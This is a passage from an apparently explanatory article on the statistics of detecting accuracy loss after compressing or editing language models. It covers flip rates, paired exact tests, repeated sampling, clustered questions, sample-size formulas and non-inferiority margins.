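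A software fault forced Kübler and colleagues to run the mathematics items for KV-FP8 on one GPU instead of eight. The change in hardware doesn't explain the result, because losses still outnumber gains by 793 to 695 without those items (p ≈ 0.006).

Two compressed versions of the larger Llama-3.3 70B each flipped 4.18% of items, but one lost 0.29 points of accuracy and the other lost 0.61.

Kübler and colleagues compare their test with two rules of thumb from Dutta and colleagues' *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024). One treats a flip rate of 5% or more as a sign of damage, and would reject the FP8 version of the 8B model. The other treats an accuracy drop of up to two points as negligible, and would accept KV-FP8. FP8 changed the result on 2,201 items, which matters to someone who relies on particular answers. But flips are evidence of lost ability only when more answers change from right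 to wrong than from wrong to right.

It takes many flips to tell whether answers change from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. At a flip rate of 9%, a ten-item suite would contain 0.9 flips on average, and a single flip can't show which direction is more common.

### Variation between questions and within them

Most people use chatbots at a temperature above zero, where the model picks each token at random, weighted by its probability. This produces many more flips than rounding does. When Kübler and colleagues ran the unmodified Llama-3.1 8B ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult general exam, about 20% of the questions flipped in each run. The result was the same in all ten runs for 5,604 questions, and the flips came from the rest, which the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

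Miller separates this kind of variation from the variation caused by the choice of questions. Let x be the model's chance of answering a particular question correctly. Some questions are easier than others, so x differs between questions, and this produces the between-question variance, Var(x). On any one question the result also varies from run to run, with a variance of x(1 − x). The average of this over all questions is the within-question variance. For n independent questions with one answer each, the variance of the score is

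( Var(x) + average of x(1 − x) ) / n.

Miller considers a case where the questions' chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The between-question variance is then 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6, so two-thirds of the total comes from randomness in the answers. If the researcher asks each question K times and averages the results, the within-question variance shrinks to 1/(6K). Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, and four cut it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the between-question variance stays at 1/12.

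The same split applies to the difference between two models. The between-question part depends on how unevenly an edit affects different questions. If an edit lowered the chance of success by exactly five percentage points on every question, this part would be zero, and a researcher who averaged enough answers would measure the same loss on any ten questions. Real edits probably affect some questions much more than others.

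Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated these quantities for more than 100,000 pairs of models. The within-question part was larger for most pairs. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from randomness in the answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, it was about one-sixth of the standard error from randomness in the answers for two versions of a model that were more alike because they had started from the same checkpoint.

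Averaging therefore helps a lot when two models are similar. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. With one answer per problem and no pairing, their scores must differ by about 11 points to be significant. Pairing the results reduces this to about eight points, and pairing and averaging together reduce it to between two and four.

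A researcher might instead run the suite several times and report the spread of the scores as the margin of error. Wang warns that this spread includes only the random variation in answers to the same question, and omits the variation that comes from which questions the researcher happened to pick.

### Repeated answers are not extra questions

Treating repeated answers as separate items in the exact paired test is also a mistake. Suppose the edited model misses one capital city that the original model got right, and the researcher runs both models five times at temperature zero with the same result. Counting five lost items would give a p-value of 0.031, which looks significant, but only one question has changed, so the correct p-value is 0.5.

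Kübler and colleagues avoid this by first averaging the results for each question and then using a permutation test. In each of many rounds, the test randomly decides, for each question, whether to swap the two models' average scores, then recalculates the overall drop. The p-value is essentially the share of rounds in which the drop is at least as large as the real one. For the lost capital city, that happens in half of the rounds, so the p-value is 0.5 again.

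In a trial of this method on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a rerun of the unmodified model scored 0.47 points higher than the baseline, even with scores averaged over 24 answers to each question. The difference wasn't significant. Limiting the model to a quarter of the text it could usually handle lowered its score by seven points, and the test detected this loss easily.

For some tests, one run of the model is enough to remove the within-question variance completely. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, the researcher can use the probability of the correct token as the score. A model that gives the right option a probability of 70% scores 0.7, the average it would approach over endless repeated runs. Rounding errors also matter less, because a small change in probability changes the score slightly instead of flipping it between 0 and 1. Miller points out that the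 method doesn't work if the model reasons in writing before it answers, because its chance of success then depends on everything it might write.

A model's average score can also fall without the model losing the underlying knowledge. Wang imagines one model that has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly and another that has a 60% chance. If each model answers every question many times and only its most common answer counts, both will get almost everything right. An edit that lowered a model from 90% to 60% would make it less consistent, which is a real loss to someone who asks each question once, but a much smaller one to someone who takes a majority vote.

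### The limit for ten questions

Miller also gives a formula for the minimum detectable drop, the smallest true drop that a comparison detects with a stated power. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, it is

2.80 × √( (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n ),

where ω² is the between-question variance of the difference, σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' within-question variances, and K is the number of answers per question. The factor 2.80 is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power.

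Suppose, as Miller does, that each model's chances of success have a variance of 1/12 across questions, and that the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5. The between-question variance of the difference is then

ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12.

Miller's 1/9 here is an arithmetic slip. With unlimited repetition, the two σ² terms disappear, and the minimum detectable drop for ten questions is 2.80 × √(1/120), or about 26 points. A one-sided test would lower the minimum to about 23 points.

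A correlation of 0.5 is reasonable for two unrelated models, but a modified model usually resembles its own baseline more closely. If the correlation is 0.9, ω² falls to 1/60. The table gives the minimum detectable drop for ten questions in both cases, with a within-question variance of 1/6 for each model:

| Answers per question | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 points | 52 points |
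| 10 | 30 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 26 points | 13 points |
| No limit | 26 points | 11 points |

The close resemblance between the models cuts the detection limit by more than half when each question is answered many times, but it hardly helps when each is answered only once, because randomness in the answers hides it. Repetition is therefore most useful for comparing closely similar models, which is usually what someone editing a model wants to do. Even then, ten questions can't reliably reveal a loss of a few points unless the correlation is extremely high.

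The true limits are probably worse than these, because the formula relies on the bell-curve approximation that Bowyer and colleagues found unreliable for small tests.

### Why a lower temperature is no cure

Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable. But Miller advises against doing it just to reduce noise, because variation that repeated runs would have removed can then remain however many times the test is run.

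On a true-or-false test, a model's chances of answering each question correctly at normal temperature might be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it always gets a question right if its chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong if its chance was below 50%. The within-question variance falls from 1/6 to zero and the between-question variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total stays at 1/4, but asking each question again no longer reduces it. Wang found a similar pattern in data from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The total noise in comparisons between models was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but at 0.2 most of it came from the choice of questions.

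The score can also change with temperature. If a model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from one-third to 100%, its average accuracy is 67% at normal temperature and 75% at temperature zero.

When the two models are nearly identical, temperature zero gives a less noisy comparison than one random answer per question, but a much noisier one than averaging many answers. Suppose an edit randomly raises or lowers the chance of success on each question by five points. At temperature zero, only questions whose chance crosses 50% will flip. That is about 5% of them, and each counts as a complete loss or gain, so the variance of the change per question is 0.05. Averaging many answers at normal temperature would record each change as five points, with a variance of 0.0025, twenty times smaller. A single answer per question at normal temperature would have a variance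 of about 0.34.

Temperature zero is still the right setting if people will use the model at temperature zero, because that is the performance the researcher wants to measure, regardless of how the setting affects noise.

### Ten versions of one question

The calculations so far assume that the questions are independent. Suppose the researcher instead writes one template, "What is A times B?", and fills in ten pairs of numbers. An edit will probably affect most of the ten questions if it damages multiplication and none if it damages something else, so the ten results provide little more information than one would.

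Statisticians call such a group of related questions a cluster. To allow for clusters, Miller uses a corrected standard error:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) ).

Here SE is the usual standard error, s_i and s_j are the scores on two different questions from the same cluster, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all such pairs in both orders. If the answers in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. To compare two models, the researcher uses the change in score on each question instead of the score.

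Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 math problems, each in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Usual standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
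| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so a ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The small ratio for RACE-H shows that scores on questions about the same passage aren't always strongly correlated.

A single cluster of m questions provides as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent questions, where ρ is the correlation between results within the cluster. If ρ is 0.5, ten versions of one template provide as much information as about 1.8 independent questions.

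The corrected standard error doesn't work for a suite whose questions all belong to one cluster. The deviations from the average cancel out, and Miller's formula for paired comparisons gives a standard error of exactly zero. The formula needs many clusters, so a researcher with time to write only ten questions should make them unrelated, unless the aim is to test a single skill.

### When the grading rule causes the drop

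A grading rule can cause a much larger change than rounding or random sampling, and the change can all go in one direction. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 1,000 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The standard testing software has two rules for extracting the final answer. The strict rule accepts only a bare number, so it rejected answers with a dollar sign in front. It discarded 617 of the 1,000 responses, including 336 that another grading program marked correct. The more flexible rule raised measured accuracy from 0.232 to 0.566 on the same outputs.

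In a further test on 200 of the questions, switching from the flexible rule to the strict one lost 91 items and gained none, even though the model hadn't changed. The exact paired test would give a p-value of 1/2^91, so chance doesn't explain the drop.

Leaving out the chat template, the standard formatting that marks which text comes from the user, also had a large effect, flipping 32% of the same 200 questions. Ten compressed versions of the model flipped 28.7% on average. Singh describes this part of the work as exploratory, and it covers only one small model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

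Kübler and colleagues left the mathematics benchmark out of their tests of Llama-3.3 70B because the grading software couldn't read the model's answers properly, and even the baseline scored close to zero. A baseline that scores zero has no correct answers to lose, so a comparison would have missed any damage. In a separate test, the 4-bit version of the model scored 17.7% against the baseline's 57.2%. The drop was much smaller when they used different software to run the model, which pointed to a bug in the original program.

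An intervention can change the format of a model's answers, so a correct answer may be marked wrong even when both models are graded by the same rule. An edited model might write "$18" where the baseline wrote "18", or give a capital city in a full sentence when the grading rule requires one word. The new format may be a real problem if another program has to read the output, but it isn't a loss of arithmetic skill or geographical knowledge. In a ten-item suite, the researcher can check for this in a minute or two by reading both models' answers to every item whose grade changed.

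## How many questions does it take to detect a loss of a given size?

If an edit switches 10% of a model's answers between right and wrong, a researcher needs about 250 questions to detect a true accuracy drop of five percentage points, and about 6,200 to detect a drop of one point. These figures assume a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, and come from a formula based on how much the measured drop varies between sets of questions.

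### How much a paired drop varies

Let D be 1 for a lost item, −1 for a gained item and 0 for an item that didn't flip. The measured accuracy drop, (b − c)/n, is the average of D over the n items in the suite.

Over the whole population of questions, the average of D is P_b − P_c, the true accuracy drop. Call this δ. The square of D is 1 for a flip in either direction and 0 for everything else, so its average is the flip rate, f = P_b + P_c. A variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, which gives

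Var(D) = f − δ².

The measured drop is an average over n independent items, so its variance is (f − δ²)/n. When the drop is small, δ² is much smaller than f, and the variance is close to f/n. For example, with a flip rate f of 10% and a drop δ of two points, f is 0.1 and δ² is 0.0004. Kübler and colleagues note that the variance is exactly f/n when there is no true drop.

An unpaired analysis adds the variances of the two scores. For two models with accuracies near 50%, that gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5/n, or 0.5/n. At a flip rate of 10%, the paired variance is 0.1/n, so the unpaired analysis would need five times as many questions for the same precision.

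Pairing reduces the variance less when the questions are easy. If both models get 90% right, the unpaired variance is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1/n, or 0.18/n, so the paired variance is 56% of it instead of 20%. Two unrelated models that each get 90% right would also have an expected flip rate of 0.18, so pairing helps to the extent that the models agree more often than they would by chance. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, which deals with medical tests on the same patients, uses that chance rate as the upper limit for disagreement. The lower limit is the difference in accuracy, because at least that share of answers must flip to produce the drop.

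### The planning formula

The standard error of the measured drop is about √(f/n). A one-sided test at the 5% level reports a loss when the measured drop is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. The measured drop scatters around the true one, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.842 standard deviations below its centre. For 80% power, the true drop must therefore be 0.842 standard errors above the test's threshold:

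δ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(f/n).

Solving for n gives

n ≈ 6.18 × f / δ².

The table shows how many items this requires. Where that number implies fewer than 30 flips, the figure in brackets is the number of items required for the exact paired test, from a binomial calculation.

| True accuracy drop | 5% flip rate | 10% flip rate | 20% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | impossible | 62 (66) | 124 (134) |
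| 5 points | 124 (134) | 247 (268) | 495 |
| 2 points | 773 | 1,546 | 3,091 |
| 1 point | 3,091 | 6,183 | 12,365 |

One cell is impossible because an edit that flips 5% of answers can't lower accuracy by more than five points, even if every flip is a loss. For each possible number of flips, the binomial calculation finds how many must be losses for a significant result and the probability of at least that many losses. It then averages these probabilities, weighting each by the probability of that number of flips.

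Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many items. For a suite of fixed size, rearranging the formula gives the minimum detectable drop, 2.49 × √(f/n). At a flip rate of 10%, that is about eight percentage points for 100 items and 2.5 for 1,000. The constant 6.18 becomes 8.56 for 90% power instead of 80%, and 7.85 for a two-sided test with 80% power.

These numbers are large for a hand-written suite, and the losses that worry researchers are often small. The compressed model KV-FP8 lost 0.79 points with a flip rate of 9%. By the formula, detecting such a loss takes about 9,000 items.

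The formula works well on real data. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Anany Kotawala applied the two-sided version to three pairs of models from a public leaderboard whose scores differed by 6.3 to 10.1 points. Kotawala calculated how many questions each comparison needed, then drew 1,000 random sets of that size from the recorded results. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of those sets.

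The exact test needs somewhat more items than the formula gives. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items and a planned power of 80%, the bell-curve version of McNemar's test typically reached 79% and the exact version 76%. The gap between the two versions is larger in small samples. Fagerland and colleagues found that detecting a difference of 25 points took an average of 42 pairs with the bell-curve version, 43 with the mid-p test and 49 with the exact test.

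All these figures assume that the questions are independent. Correcting for clustering raised Kotawala's estimate from 432 questions to 13,621 for one pair of leaderboard models whose gap came mostly from certain subjects.

### Where the formula breaks down

For ten items and a flip rate of 10%, the formula gives a minimum detectable drop of 2.49 × √(0.1/10), or 25 points. A drop that large is impossible, because the drop can't exceed 10 points when only 10% of answers flip.

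The formula gives a possible answer only if n × f, the expected number of flips, is at least 6.18. A ten-item suite would need a flip rate of 62% to reach that minimum. The exact calculation gives a similar minimum of between six and seven expected flips when every flip is a loss, but the suite has to be much longer if the edit also causes gains.

Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* gives a more precise version that keeps the δ² term:

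n = ( z_α √f + z_β √(f − δ²) )² / δ².

Sabr Research uses 1.96 for the first z, for a two-sided test. With 1.645 for a one-sided test and 0.842 for the power, the refined formula gives about 245 items for a five-point drop at a flip rate of 10%, while the simpler formula gives 247. The refined formula is still inaccurate for very short suites. If an edit changes half of all answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, the formula gives ten items for 80% power, but the exact test has only 62% power with ten items. Below about 30 expected flips, the binomial distribution or a simulation is better than either formula.

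### Why the drop alone is not enough

Kübler and colleagues explain that the number of questions needed to detect a one-point drop varies, because power also depends on the flip rate. In the table above, the number needed ranges from about 3,100 to about 12,400.

A drop of a given size is harder to detect when more answers flip. Suppose a model's score falls by five points on 200 questions, a net loss of ten. If the model lost ten questions and gained none, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.001. If it lost 25 and gained 15, the drop is the same but the p-value is 0.077. The 30 extra flips are split evenly between losses and gains, so they add noise without adding to the drop.

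This might seem to contradict the rule that only flips carry information. But more flips do help if the proportion of losses among them stays the same, because the drop then grows with the flip rate. If q is the share of flips that are losses, the drop is f × (2q − 1), and the planning formula becomes a formula for the number of flips:

number of flips ≈ 6.18 / (2q − 1)².

About 25 flips are enough when 75% of them are losses, about 155 when 60% are, and about 620 when 55% are.

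*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, applies the same reasoning with an exact two-sided test. With nine flips, about 91% must go in one direction for the test to have 80% power. Detecting a three-to-one split with the same power takes about 30 flips. *Qistas* originally planned 30 question pairs for its test of uneven refusals, but raised the number to 50 because 30 could have detected only very large differences. Even with 50 pairs, 60% would have to flip to reach 30 flips.

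Flip rates vary widely between real comparisons. Two neighbouring pairs of models on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard had similar gaps of 1.73 and 1.88 points, but Kotawala estimated that detecting them would take 778 questions for the first pair and 5,786 for the second, before any correction for clustering. These estimates imply flip rates of about 3% and 26%. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, one type of change had flip rates of only 2.5% to 7.5%. The audit therefore treats a 3.0-point gain from that change as stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain from another change that flipped more answers.

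The researcher has to estimate the flip rate before choosing the number of questions. Earlier interventions of the same kind are a good guide, and a rerun of the unmodified model gives a rough minimum. The researcher can also run a first batch of questions and count the flips without looking at how many were losses. If the edit did no overall harm, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, however many flips there are. The count can therefore be used to decide how many more questions to ask without increasing the rate of false alarms, but looking at the direction of the flips before deciding would increase it.

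### More answers or more questions?

The flip-rate formula works for one answer per question. For models that answer each question several times, a researcher can solve Miller's formula for the minimum detectable drop for n:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here the two models can give different numbers of answers per question, K_A and K_B. With one right-or-wrong answer from each model, the between-question variance ω² and the two within-question variances add up to f − δ², so the two approaches give the same result.

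Miller's worked example looks for a difference of three points with a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power. It assumes no randomness in the answers, chances of success that are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Miller arrives at 969 questions, but this uses the mistaken value of 1/9 for ω². The assumptions actually give 1/12, so the answer is

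n = 7.85 × (1/12) / 0.03² ≈ 727.

The same error affects another of Miller's examples, an evaluation with 198 questions. According to Miller, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. With the correct variance, the minimum falls from 12.9 points to 6.8. Miller's advice that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions still holds after both corrections, though it is slightly more cautious than the example requires.

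An edited model usually resembles its baseline more closely than this. If the correlation is 0.9 and each model has a within-question variance of 1/6, detecting a three-point difference takes:

| Answers per question | Questions needed | Total answers from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,052 | 3,052 |
| 10 | 436 | 4,360 |
| 100 | 174 | 17,400 |

Asking each question ten times reduces the number of questions needed by 86% but raises the total number of answers by 43%. Someone drawing questions from a large existing benchmark should usually ask more questions once each, since this takes the fewest answers. Someone writing questions by hand may prefer to ask fewer questions repeatedly, because repeating a question takes computer time rather than their own. Repetition doesn't reduce the variance between questions, so this example would need about 145 questions even with unlimited repetition.

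### Choosing a calculator

Many power calculators assume that the two models answered different questions. The standard power calculation in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing language models, makes this assumption, but the library also offers a simulation that allows for questions that are hard for both models. Sabr Research calculates that detecting a difference between accuracies of 80% and 82% would take 6,039 questions for each model with independent samples. A paired comparison would take 1,372 questions if the models agreed on 93% of them.

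Multiplying an unpaired calculator's output by one minus the correlation between the models' results can give too few questions. Kotawala tried this with five calculators and formulas, for accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30. The comparison needs 1,028 questions, but three of the five gave 515. Those three results account for the variance of only one model's score, while the difference between two scores includes the variance of both.

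The free program G*Power has an exact option for McNemar's test. According to *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, the user chooses a one-sided or two-sided test and enters the flip rate and an odds ratio. The odds ratio here is the expected number of losses divided by the expected number of gains.

### An early warning, and a recent example

In the 2020 paper *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Dallas Card and colleagues warned that language researchers were largely ignoring statistical power. In one of their examples, a new model is two percentage points more accurate than an old one, and both are given a 500-question test. The models agree on 90% of the questions, so the new model alone is right on 6% and the old model alone on 4%. When they simulated many such tests and applied McNemar's test to each, only about 25% gave a significant result.

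With 2,000 questions, the power was nearly 80%. The original 500 would have been enough if the new model had been four points better, or if the two models had agreed on 97.5% of the questions. This kind of simulation works for almost any test and any number of questions, and it takes only minutes on a laptop.

Card and colleagues also looked at GLUE, a popular collection of language tests. For the smallest test, with 147 questions, they estimated that a new model would have to beat the best existing one by 5.3 points for 80% power. Claimed improvements on that test averaged 1.7 points. For another test, with 1,821 questions, the minimum detectable difference was about one point, but claimed improvements averaged 0.6 points. They estimated that only 46% of the published comparisons they examined had adequate power. These figures are for detecting improvements, but the calculation is the same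 for losses.

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, tested whether warnings help AI agents recover when a software tool returns faulty data. Several control comparisons found no clear difference, so they used simulations to work out the smallest difference each could have detected with 80% power. This was 17 to 19 points for five comparisons with 114 pairs of results, and 23 points for one with 50 pairs. They conclude that these null results can't show that two conditions are equivalent.

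The flip counts suggest that some of these figures are too high. In one comparison with 114 pairs, only ten results flipped, and the two-sided formula gives a minimum detectable loss of about eight points instead of the published 17, probably because the simulation assumed a much higher flip rate. The pairs weren't fully independent, since they came from 57 tasks that two models each attempted, but counting each task once would raise the minimum to only about 11 points. In the comparison with 50 pairs, 18 results flipped, and the formula gives 24 points, close to the published 23. Even eight points is a large loss for an intervention that is supposed to not affect a model's abilities, and these comparisons were five to eleven times as long as a ten-item suite.

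### Removing questions that never flip

Items whose result never changes when the model is modified add nothing to the test's power, so if they make up half of a benchmark, removing them halves the number of items to run without making a loss harder to detect.

The difficulty is knowing which questions will flip. Kübler and colleagues used the ten runs of the unmodified Llama-3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro as a guide. They reasoned that if random variation in the answers never changed the result on a question, compression probably wouldn't either. They removed those questions and then checked how many of the flips caused by two compressed versions were on the questions they had kept:

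| Compressed version | Flips on all 12,032 questions | Flips on the 6,807 kept | Share of flips kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 2,472 (20.5%) | 2,116 (31.1%) | 86% |
| KV-FP8 | 1,864 (15.5%) | 1,662 (24.4%) | 89% |

The published counts are slightly inconsistent, because removing the 5,604 questions that never changed would leave 6,428, not 6,807. By the published figures, the test became 43% shorter but lost only 11% to 14% of the flips. Removing the same number of questions at random would have lost about 43% of the flips.

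Trimming suits compression, which adds small errors throughout the model and mostly changes answers that were already uncertain. It may work poorly for a weight edit or unlearning, which can make a model consistently wrong about something it used to get right every time. Trimming removes the questions that would reveal this damage, because the baseline always answered them correctly. Even with compression, 356 flips in one version and 202 in the other were on questions that trimming had removed.

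Trimming therefore makes most sense for someone comparing many similar interventions who has already checked a few on the full set. A researcher trying a new kind of edit should keep at least a random sample of the questions the baseline always gets right.

Keeping only the questions that the baseline answered correctly is also a mistake, because every flip is then a loss. Even a rerun of the unmodified model could only match the original score or fall below it. The exact paired test assumes that flips are equally likely to be gains or losses when there is no real change in capability. That assumption fails here, so a handful of harmless flips could give a significant result.

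### Combining several tasks

A researcher who needs hundreds of questions will probably draw them from several subjects or benchmarks. Testing each one separately at the 5% level creates too many false alarms. With six independent tasks, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 26%. Kübler and colleagues describe three ways to get a single p-value for all the tasks together.

The pooled test adds up the lost items and the gained items across all tasks, then applies the exact paired test to the two totals. Every item counts equally, so the result doesn't depend on how the researcher divides the questions into tasks.

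The largest-drop test is based on the task with the strongest sign of damage. For each task, the researcher calculates (b − c)/√(b + c), which measures how far losses exceed gains relative to chance, and takes the largest value. The researcher then runs many simulations in which every flip is randomly made a loss or a gain with equal probability, and records the largest value across tasks in each one. The p-value is the share of simulations in which the largest value is at least as large as the observed one.

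Fisher's method calculates a p-value for each task with the exact paired test and combines them as

−2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T),

where T is the number of tasks. The researcher compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom, a standard curve that most statistical software includes. One very small p-value can make the total large, but so can several moderately small ones.

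Suppose a suite covers four subjects. In one case the edit damages only arithmetic, and in another it does a little damage everywhere:

| Result | Pooled test | Largest-drop test | Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: 9 lost, 0 gained. Other three subjects: 5 lost, 5 gained in each | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.053 |
| All four subjects: 8 lost, 3 gained in each | 0.002 | 0.38 | 0.026 |

The pooled test misses the damage to arithmetic because the other subjects add 30 flips with no overall loss. The largest-drop test easily detects it but misses the general damage because no single subject looks unusual. Fisher's method falls between the other two in both cases.

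Kübler and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with up to 20 tasks, each with between 500 and 10,000 items and a flip rate of 10%. The pooled test was the most powerful when every task lost 0.4 points of accuracy, and the largest-drop test was the most powerful when one task lost 1.6 points and the others lost nothing. The largest-drop test also gave stronger evidence of a loss in one of their compressed versions of Llama-3.1 8B, which lost 577 items and gained 549 across six benchmarks. The pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, but on one benchmark the model lost 17 items and gained only four, and the largest-drop test gave a p-value of 0.014.

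The largest-drop test suits an edit to a narrow piece of knowledge, which might damage one subject and leave the rest alone. Pooling suits compression, which is more likely to do slight damage everywhere. Fisher's method is reasonable when the researcher doesn't know which pattern to expect. The researcher should choose a test before seeing the results, because running all three and reporting damage if any is significant could raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to as much as 15%. Kübler and colleagues do report damage if any of the three is significant, and found that the actual rate was usually lower because the tests often agree.

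## When does a test support the claim that nothing was lost?

Suppose the exact paired test on the ten questions gives a p-value of 0.5, so the researcher reports that the edit caused "no significant drop in capability". The report is accurate, but many readers will take it to mean that the edit did no damage. A result can be non-significant because there was no drop, or because the suite is too short to reveal one.

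If an edit flips 10% of answers and lowers true accuracy by five points, the exact test would find no significant drop more than 99.9% of the time on a ten-item suite, about 65% of the time on 100 items, and less than 1% of the time on 1,000 items. A researcher could therefore make a finding of no damage more likely by asking fewer questions. To support the claim that nothing was lost, the researcher needs a test that is harder to pass with a shorter suite.

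### Reversing the burden of proof

The exact paired test assumes that the edit did no overall harm, and rejecting that assumption is evidence of a loss. A non-inferiority test instead assumes that the loss is unacceptably large, so rejecting its null hypothesis is evidence that the loss is acceptable. The researcher first chooses a margin m, the largest accuracy drop that would be acceptable. If δ is the true accuracy drop, the null hypothesis is δ ≥ m and the alternative is δ < m.

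According to *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), which develops such tests for prediction models, they are useful when a new model is simpler or cheaper than the old one and so only has to be not meaningfully worse. An edited model is in a similar position, since nobody expects an edit that corrects a chief executive's name to improve the model's arithmetic.

The calculation uses the measured drop, d = (b − c)/n, and its standard error:

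SE = √( ((b + c)/n − d²) / n ).

The one-sided 95% upper bound on the true drop is d + 1.645 × SE, where d is the observed drop and SE is its standard error. If the bound is below the margin m, the test supports the claim that any loss is smaller than m. A short suite has a large standard error, so its upper bound will usually exceed m.

An equivalence test also rules out a gain as large as the margin. Its null hypothesis is that the true change is at least m in either direction. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST), one against a loss of m and one against a gain of m, and both must be significant at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the interval d ± 1.645 × SE lies between −m and m. It is a 90% interval because each test leaves 5% outside.

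Someone checking for damage needs only the non-inferiority test, since an unexpected gain does no harm. An equivalence test suits a measure that should return to its old level. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, trained small models on Dutch literary works and then used unlearning to remove some of the works. They planned an equivalence test of whether the similarity between the models' writing and the removed works had returned to the original model's level. A higher score would mean that the models still imitated the works, and a lower one would mean that the unlearning had gone too far.

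Both tests use a normal approximation, which is unreliable when few items flip. If no items were lost, the researcher can instead use the exact upper bound on the loss rate, which is 26% for ten items. Because gains can only reduce the net drop, this is also an upper bound on the drop. With no losses, a suite needs at least 59 items to bring the bound below a margin of five points, 149 for two points, and 299 for one point.

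### Four possible verdicts

A single confidence interval for the loss in accuracy can show both whether there was a loss and whether it is acceptable. If the whole interval is above zero, the model lost accuracy. If the whole interval is below the margin, the loss is acceptable. The table applies this to three compressed versions of Llama-3.1 8B that Kübler and colleagues tested, with a margin of two points. The last row shows what would happen if KV-FP8 lost and gained items at the same rates on a much shorter test.

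| Compressed version | Items | 90% interval for the accuracy drop (points) | Loss shown? | Drop shown to be under 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 25,282 | 1.37 to 2.10 | Yes | No |
| KV-FP8 | 25,282 | 0.48 to 1.10 | Yes | Yes |
| FP8 | 25,282 | −0.35 to 0.26 | No | Yes |
| KV-FP8, shorter test | 1,000 | −0.78 to 2.35 | No | No |

KV-FP8 lost accuracy, but by less than the two-point margin. A long test can detect a loss that is too small to matter. Whether a loss counts as too small depends on the margin, and KV-FP8 would fail with a margin of one point.

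With 4-bit weights, the loss is certainly more than one point, but the test can't quite show that it is under two. On the shorter test, the model with KV-FP8 might have lost nothing or more than two points. The researcher could report that interval, but couldn't claim that KV-FP8 did damage or that it was safe. Short suites nearly always give inconclusive results like this.

### How many items it takes to rule out a loss

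The non-inferiority test passes when the measured drop is less than m − 1.645 × SE. If the edit did no overall harm, the measured drop scatters around zero, and 80% of the time it will be less than 0.842 standard errors above zero. For 80% power, m must therefore be 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors. The standard error is about √(f/n), where f is the flip rate, so

n ≈ 6.18 × f / m².

This is the formula for detecting a drop, with the margin in place of the drop. At a flip rate of 10%, about 1,550 items are enough to detect a two-point drop if there is one, or to rule it out if nothing was lost. Both tests distinguish a drop of zero from a drop of m, and they differ only in which one they assume at the start. *Superiority and non-inferiority* points out the same symmetry in medical trials, where it holds if the two treatments are equally effective.

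If the edit did cause a small loss, the test has to distinguish that loss from the margin, and the formula becomes

n ≈ 6.18 × f / (m − δ)².

With a margin of two points and a flip rate of 10%, a test needs about 1,550 items if the true loss is zero, 2,750 if it is half a point, and 6,200 if it is one point. Few interventions leave accuracy exactly unchanged, so a researcher should plan for a small loss.

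### Choosing the margin

A margin of two points means accepting up to one extra wrong answer in every 50. If people ask the model a million questions a day, that could be 20,000 more wrong answers a day. A stricter margin would expose users to fewer extra errors, but the researcher needs four times as many test items to halve the margin.

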